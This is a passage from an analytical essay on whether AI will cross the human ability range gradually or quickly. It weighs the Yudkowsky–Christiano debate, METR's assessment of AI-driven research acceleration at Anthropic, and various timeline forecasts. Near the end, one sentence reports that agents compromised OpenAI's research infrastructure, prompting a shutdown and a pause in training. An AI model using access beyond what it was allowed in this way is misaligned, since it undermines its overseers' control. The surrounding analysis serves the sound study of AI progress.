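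Another commenter, who was unsure of the idea, suggested that performance depends on at least intelligence and knowledge, and that a lot of knowledge can make up for mediocre intelligence. Models have read more than any person could, including many worked solutions, and this may hide how poorly they reason. Extra knowledge raises performance less than extra intelligence does, so models will move slowly through the human range if developers mostly add knowledge.

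As an invented example, suppose each doubling of a model's knowledge adds one point to its performance, and one improvement in reasoning adds ten. A developer who can only add knowledge then needs ten doublings, or 1,024 times as much knowledge, to match one improvement in reasoning. If knowledge doubles every six months, that takes five years. If somebody finds out how to improve reasoning directly, the model might gain ten points at once.

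The main evidence for this account is that people learn from fewer examples. A person improves much more over a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does. But researchers have had little reason to make game programs learn from few games, because a program can easily play itself millions of times. These programs are also small. By one commenter's very rough estimate, they are about a hundredth the size of language models, which are a tenth to a hundredth the size of a human brain. Larger networks generally learn more from each example, so a program a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than a brain should learn slowly even if its learning method is as good as the brain's.

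The same commenter doubted that reasoning is separable from knowledge in people. Human infants differ from young chimpanzees more in how faithfully they copy others than in general problem-solving skill. People also find it hard to transfer learning from one field to a distant one, and some Nobel laureates hold foolish opinions outside their own subject. If general intelligence in humans is largely a store of learned methods, there may be no separate reasoning ability for a future AI to have more of.

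**Computing power.** Greenblatt's own view was that performance rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power that developers use effectively:

ability = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

If computing power grows by the same factor every year, then

yearly gain in ability = b × log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

so ability rises by the same amount each year. Suppose that the human range is as wide as the gain from a 10,000-fold increase in computing power. At fourfold growth a year, the crossing takes 6.6 years. At tenfold growth it takes four years, and at hundredfold growth two. A crossing in one month would require the whole 10,000-fold increase within that month. Better training methods count as extra computing power here, because they allow the same hardware to produce a stronger model.

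This account describes the record well and offers a clear warning of changes in pace, since progress should slow if spending stops growing and methods stop improving, and speed up if either trend accelerates. It doesn't explain why crossing the human range should take a 10,000-fold increase rather than a twofold one, which is what the two sides disagree about. Future progress would also depend on the growth factor, which AI might raise by doing AI research.

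Finally, people may differ a lot in ability. One writer argued that in fields such as mathematics, physics and chess, the median practitioner is often much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. AI Impacts had pointed out that people with similar brains can perform very differently. Even a fast-improving machine may therefore have a wide range to cross.

One commenter compared humans with other animals using an old experiment on learning to pick the odd one out of several objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 attempts, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The gap between the children and the best humans was 622 attempts, slightly more than the 550 between the chimpanzees and the children. The difference is starker in ratios. The chimpanzees needed 1.7 times as many attempts as the children, who needed 5.5 times as many as the best humans. On this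 task, the human range looks wider than the step from chimpanzee to human, but much of the gap within our species may be due to age because the lower human group was made up of small children.

Training also widens the range of human ability. A thousand years ago the median person could neither write nor do arithmetic, and schools changed that without changing people's innate ability. An AI that gets all the schooling at once may quickly cross the part of the range that reflects education. If it is slow anywhere, it may be in the part that reflects talent.

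The four explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for something. They differ in what they imply for a future system.

| Explanation | Expected above human level | Would a new kind of AI also be slow? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Slower, except where computers can check the answers | Not if it learns without human examples |
| Knowledge in place of reasoning | Slow until someone improves reasoning directly, then a jump | No, if it reasons better |
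| Logarithm of computing power | Steady while computing power keeps multiplying | Only if the same relation holds for it |
| A wide human range | No particular change of pace | Yes |

A defender of the restated argument most needs to answer the last row. Chess and Go programs took decades to cross the human range, and most of them did not imitate people, so imitation cannot be the only reason machines cross it slowly. The ImageNet result points the other way, since machines took only three years to cross the range for labelling photographs. The width of the range evidently varies between tasks, and nobody knows how wide it would be for general intelligence in a machine that is not a language model.

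### How far the record should move someone

The weight of the record as evidence depends on what each side expected beforehand. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence on one view / chance of it on the other)

Suppose someone in 2019 thought the gradual view and the fast-crossing view were equally likely. Suppose they also thought AI had a 60% chance of spending years near human level if the gradual view was true, and a 5% chance if the fast-crossing view was true. The evidence that AI did spend years near human level then multiplies the odds in favor of the gradual view by 60/5, or 12, which raises its probability from 50% to 12/13, or about 92%.

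The answer depends on the two percentages, which are guesses. A defender might object that Yudkowsky allowed for two years and that a chart without dates is compatible with any outcome. If, on that basis, the evidence had a 20% chance under the fast-crossing view, the odds would move only to 3 to 1, leaving the gradual view at 75%. Other evidence also counts. If Yudkowsky thought an Olympiad gold by 2025 was twice as likely as Christiano did, that result halves the odds for the gradual view from 12 to 1 to 6 to 1, or 86%.

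Multiplying by 12 again for every benchmark would be a mistake, because MMLU, GPQA and METR's tasks measured many of the same models in the same years. A person who already knew the first result should have found the others unsurprising. Treating three such results as independent would give odds of 1,728 to 1, which is far more confidence than one family of AI systems can justify.

Suppose the defender restates the view so that it covers only a future kind of AI. The restated view gives no reason to expect language models to be quick, so their slow progress is also about 60% likely if that view is true. The factor is then 60/60, or 1, and even odds stay even. Yudkowsky's answer about GPT-3 suggests a factor a little above 1. If it were 1.5, the probability of the gradual view would rise from 50% to 60%.

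In practice, people in 2019 did not keep the two versions apart. The table divides the fast-crossing view's half equally between them.

| View | Before | Chance it gave to years near human level | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| Fast crossing by any AI | 25% | 5% | 3% |
| Fast crossing only by a future kind of AI | 25% | 60% | 32% |

The original claim becomes very unlikely, while the gradual view remains exactly twice as likely as the restated claim. The restated claim rises from 25% to 32% only because it gains some of the probability that the original lost.

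The result also depends on how probable people considered the restated version before they knew how language models would turn out. If it warranted a probability of only 5% in 2019 and the original 45%, the gradual view would end at 85%, the original at 6% and the restated version at 9%. Someone who first thought of the exemption in 2025 would not be justified in giving it half of the original's share.

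Some of that share is legitimate, because both sides saw early that it might be hard to find predictions on which they differed. When Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology, he allowed that their views might make identical predictions until general AI arrived, though he thought this unlikely. Yudkowsky noted that the two had spent a fair amount of time trying to find points on which they would disagree before then.

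### What the restatement costs

If language models are the wrong kind of mind to test the argument, then neither their years of slow progress nor their quick gains, such as the Olympiad gold and the rapid improvement on freelance projects, are evidence about how fast AI will cross the human range. In his reply on X, Yudkowsky pointed to a bet he had won on language models' results and also doubted that earlier models had even been at the village idiot's level. A defender can consistently make either argument but has to be careful about making both.

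The restated argument also needs the premise that someone will build the new kind of AI. Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance of that, and a 70% chance that such a system, if built, would cross the human range quickly. That person should then give the whole claim a 28% chance. The first probability should fall as language models and their successors take over more kinds of work, because developers will have less reason to look for a replacement. It might rise again if those models help researchers find one.

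If the new kind of AI arrives after language models have passed people at most work, it may cross the human range quickly and yet make less difference. Its developers would have strong AI systems to help examine it, and it would not be the first machine to exceed human ability. But that help is useful only if the older systems are trustworthy, and years of testing language models may teach people little about a mind that works differently, which is the part of the old warning that the restatement preserves best.

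The main drawback of restating the argument is that it becomes harder to test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) accuses Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had just published a book together, of making claims that can't be falsified. It focuses on Yudkowsky partly because Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu could find no standard text that unites people who worry about AI risk. The three have a stake in the dispute, since they wrote for the website of their own company, Mechanize, and open by noting that critics accuse its work of endangering the world. Their charge fits the restated argument if its defenders decide which systems count only after seeing the results, because they could then dismiss any AI that crosses the human range slowly as the wrong kind.

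A defender can avoid this by saying in advance what would make a system the right kind. There are two candidates in the exchange. The first is that the system can learn an unfamiliar game or trade from about as many examples as a person needs. The second, which follows from Ruthenis's account of the old scenario, is that a single training process takes the system from random numbers past ordinary human ability on many tasks, without people redesigning it along the way. Researchers could check for either and then time how long the system took to pass the best people.

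## Could AI that does AI research end the gradual pace?

AI that does AI research could end the gradual pace. METR estimates that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the previous nineteen months, probably because those models now help with the research. Crossing the human range in weeks would take a much larger speed-up. Whether that happens depends on whether AI speeds up research more than research gets harder, and much of the best evidence on this is confidential.

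### How the feedback works

Arguments that AI will cross the human range in weeks rely on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI sooner. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that this loop could produce in months the progress that would take many years at the current rate.

Suppose that each stage of progress makes researchers s times as fast, because they have better AI to help them, and makes the next stage d times as hard, because they have used up the easier ideas. Then

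time for the next stage = time for the last stage × d / s

In Bostrom's terms, s is the growth in optimization power and d is the growth in recalcitrance, and each stage takes d/s times as long as the one before. If the first stage takes a year and d/s is one half, the stages take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and even an endless series of them fits into two years. If d/s is 0.9, the endless series takes ten years. If s and d are equal, every stage takes a year, and if d is larger, progress slows down. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR in July 2026, discussed an economic model of whether the feedback could sustain itself.

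The record up to 2025 is informative about d but says little about s, because people did most of the research in those years. Companies made up for ideas getting harder to find by hiring more researchers and buying more processors, but the researchers did not think any faster. The smooth curves therefore show how quickly human researchers with growing budgets improve models, which is a poor guide to what happens once the models do much of the work.

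Until June 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people there worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. These figures count time spent on failed attempts the same as useful time, so they do not mean that research labour had quadrupled.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at the feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they had about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and internal data on benchmarks, the computing power used for training, headcount and AI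 use. They did not ask to try unreleased models themselves and were not given the chance. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Most of the team concluded that, on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the rate of the baseline period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

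The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Such an index has no natural unit, so the estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would be hardly any speed-up, to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

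The figure also depends on which models are included, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included those of all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Including unreleased models instead strengthens the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend, but he thinks this explanation fails once the internal models are included.

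Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR adds that even the people who saw this material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

There is some reason to trust it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a motive to look fast, but its public statements had erred toward understating its speed. In August it wrote that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in it.

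The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

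### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR's subjective estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace had doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. METR's reasons for the estimate are redacted, and Anthropic's staff did not agree with one another. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

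A similar speed-up has happened before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so most of the baseline period falls after that change. If the two indices are comparable, Anthropic's recent pace is over three times what was normal in 2022 and 2023, and the first of the two speed-ups behind that increase did not come from AI doing research.

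The recent speedup could also have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes it to developers shifting computing power into reinforcement learning. They could multiply the reinforcement learning budget quickly while it was small, but growth should slow again in 2026 or 2027, once that budget takes up a large share of all spending. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in the speedup in late 2025. But the pace had not dropped by October 2026, which fits better with a cause that was still growing.

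METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. This leaves open the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which

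pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour and computing power grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. However, he infers from Anthropic's incentives that it added computing power, and if it did so because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still indirectly caused that part of the gain. The distinction between labour and computing power matters to the feedback loop mainly because processors cost money and take time to build, whereas a better model is available to every researcher at once.

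### Cotra's arithmetic

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling, if the whole speed-up is real, implies a far larger change in researchers' work than one might expect. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. Her calculation has three steps.

**From overall progress to software.** A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, which includes the training methods and the design of the model. Suppose that over some period hardware used to contribute a factor of 10 and software a factor of 100, or three powers of ten together. Twice the pace means six powers of ten in the same period. If training compute keeps its old pace, it still supplies one, so software has to supply five instead of two, and its progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. In general,

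software speed-up = 2 + (hardware growth / software growth)

with both growth rates in powers of ten. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so software progress depends on both labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so that the pace of software progress is the square root of their product, and that experiment compute stays on its old trend. Labour must then rise by the square of the software speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

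Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power made up for this, but the number of people is still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to cover the difference. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to perhaps 10 times. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of progress at the old pace made further progress 40% harder, and that ordinary growth in staff and computing power just kept up. When software progress first becomes 2.5 times as fast, it needs about 6 times the labour. To stay at that pace, it needs 10 times the labour after six months and 17 times after a year.

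The assumption about the relative weight of labour and experiments has the largest effect. The table varies the exponent on labour, gives the remaining weight to experiment compute, and does not account for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Exponent on labour | Labour needed if software progress doubles | Labour needed if it triples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
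| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

If experiments are the scarcer input, as in the bottom row, researchers would need an implausibly large boost from AI, which would suggest that something other than AI labour caused much of the speed-up. More computing power for experiments lowers the required boost. With Greenblatt's exponents and twice the computing power that the old trend would have provided, it falls to between 2 and 4 times.

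The starting figure is just as uncertain. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress corresponds to about 2 to 16 times the labour under Cotra's assumptions, with hardware growing half as fast as software. Her figure of 10 is a reasonable central estimate if AI has truly doubled overall progress, but it is much too high if the true multiple is 1.4.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain in labour to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. This is more demanding than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Redwood Research's April 2026 post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same idea. In it, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were yet worth as much as having all its technical staff do everything four times as fast.

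Other evidence on labour is weaker. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put the gain from the best internal model at about 12 times on average in October, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. The staff answered with emoji, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times the value, and METR had some doubts about even the value estimate. If Anthropic's staff overstate in the same proportion, their actual gain would be 6 to 8 times.

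Code is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that researchers' total output must still have more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. For example, if coding counts for a third of research and combines with the rest as labour combines with computing power above, eight times as much coding doubles total output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and language models may well write longer code than people do.

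### Experiments, judgment and pauses

The loop could still run into limits, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. The finding is significant because METR had inside access, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

Computing power for experiments is the most likely limit on this feedback. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more to recent growth in capability than anything else. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. The importance of algorithms makes the feedback more plausible, since AI that improves them is working on the largest source of progress. It also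 lowers Cotra's requirement. If hardware grew only a quarter as fast as software, software progress has to be 2.25 times as fast, which takes about 5 times as much labour. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments.

Cotra's formula gives a rough estimate of how much this limits the speed. At the fastest reported rate, time horizons would take about 25 months to grow from 16 hours to 2,000. Doing that in one month would require overall progress to be 25 times as fast. If hardware grows half as fast as software and keeps its old pace, software progress would have to be 37 times as fast, which takes almost 1,400 times the labour. A company might be able to run that many copies of a model, but copies working in parallel add less than one researcher working faster by the same factor.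 The formula also favours fast progress, because it assumes labour can replace experiments without limit. If testing an idea takes some minimum amount of computing power, the available computing power limits the speed of progress, however much labour is added.

Money can raise that ceiling, but it takes years. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in spring 2026. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more processors and therefore more experiments. This loop is slower than the one through research labour because it requires building data centres.

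OpenAI's measures fit a speed-up in some parts of its research but not yet all. In August 2026 its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. Requests for help in one of the main technical support channels fell. Fewer people came to several teams' advice sessions, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. OpenAI does not attribute all of this to agents, because its computing power had also grown a lot, and it expects a smaller gain in overall progress than in these measures. As agents take over the work that is easy to automate, researchers spend more of their time on the rest, which limits how fast the whole project can go. If human decisions that agents cannot speed up take a fifth of a project's time, even instant agents would make the project only five times as fast.

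People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and when models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, the researchers considered none of them useful. This supports the idea that judgment will limit the loop of AI improving AI for a while. In November OpenAI added its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to its measures of research output, which also include lines of code and experiments. A capability index is a better test of whether the loop is working, because a lab can produce more code and run more experiments without getting a better model.

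Companies can also slow down on purpose. On 20 July OpenAI shut down part of its training system after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. But restricting one model may achieve little. When OpenAI tightened the rules for its Astra models in August, computing power for them fell by a further 59% within a week, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

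### Forecasts, and whether they count as fast

Forecasts differ by more than twenty years, largely because forecasters differ in how seriously they take the feedback. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, each gain in research speed adds to the next, and superintelligence (AI far beyond the best people) arrives within a year. She presents this as what a naive reading of the evidence implies. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, updated its forecast on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

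The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of much slower progress. Its panel estimated when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests, answered 2047.

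| Forecast | Event | Time from December 2026 | Fast in which sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's naive extrapolation | Superintelligence by November 2027 | Up to 11 months | Months |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (35% to 65%) | Up to 13 months | Months to about a year |
| *METR Time Horizons* | General AI around early 2029 (median) | A little over 2 years | A few years |
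| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in 2047 or 2050 | 20 to 24 years | Neither weeks nor a few years |

None of these forecasts has AI crossing the human range in weeks, which is what "fast" originally meant. Cotra's and the AI Futures Project's forecasts fit within the two years that Yudkowsky's core argument allowed, but only if the crossing is counted from late 2026. If it is counted from late 2022, when models passed average people on technical tests, the crossing takes four to five years even on Cotra's extrapolation. The forecasts also predict different events. Neither general AI nor a system that beats nine in ten professionals has to surpass the best experts, so the last two rows understate the time to the top of the human range.

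The short forecasts depend partly on METR's assessment. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, so if the true speedup there is 1.4 times and not 2, both its forecast and Cotra's lose much of their support. The slow forecast is weak for a different reason, which is that the panel answered in April and May 2026, before AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem and before METR's assessment. Experts close to the subject were also surprised. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A date in the late 2040s now requires either that the feedback stalls soon or that some non-physical occupations can't be automated for decades. The second is easier to believe, since the event the panel forecast covers every such occupation.

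Progress can be much faster at the end than its average speed suggests. Going from the 16-hour tasks of spring 2026 to 2,000-hour tasks takes about seven doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and the feedback makes each later one shorter than the one before by the same proportion.

| Each doubling compared with the last | All seven doublings | The last four (128 to 2,000 hours) |
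|---|---|---|
| Equally long | 25 months | 14 months |
| 20% shorter | 14 months | 5½ months |
| Half as long | 7 months | 26 days |

In the bottom row, the whole stretch takes seven months, but models go from projects of about three weeks to projects of a year in less than one month. Someone who counts a system as human-level only when it can do a month's work alone would therefore see AI cross the human range in weeks, after years of gradual progress. The second doubling, which would take less than two months, would give a short but visible warning. To notice it in time, METR would need long tasks that it does not yet have, and the companies would have to share results from unreleased models.
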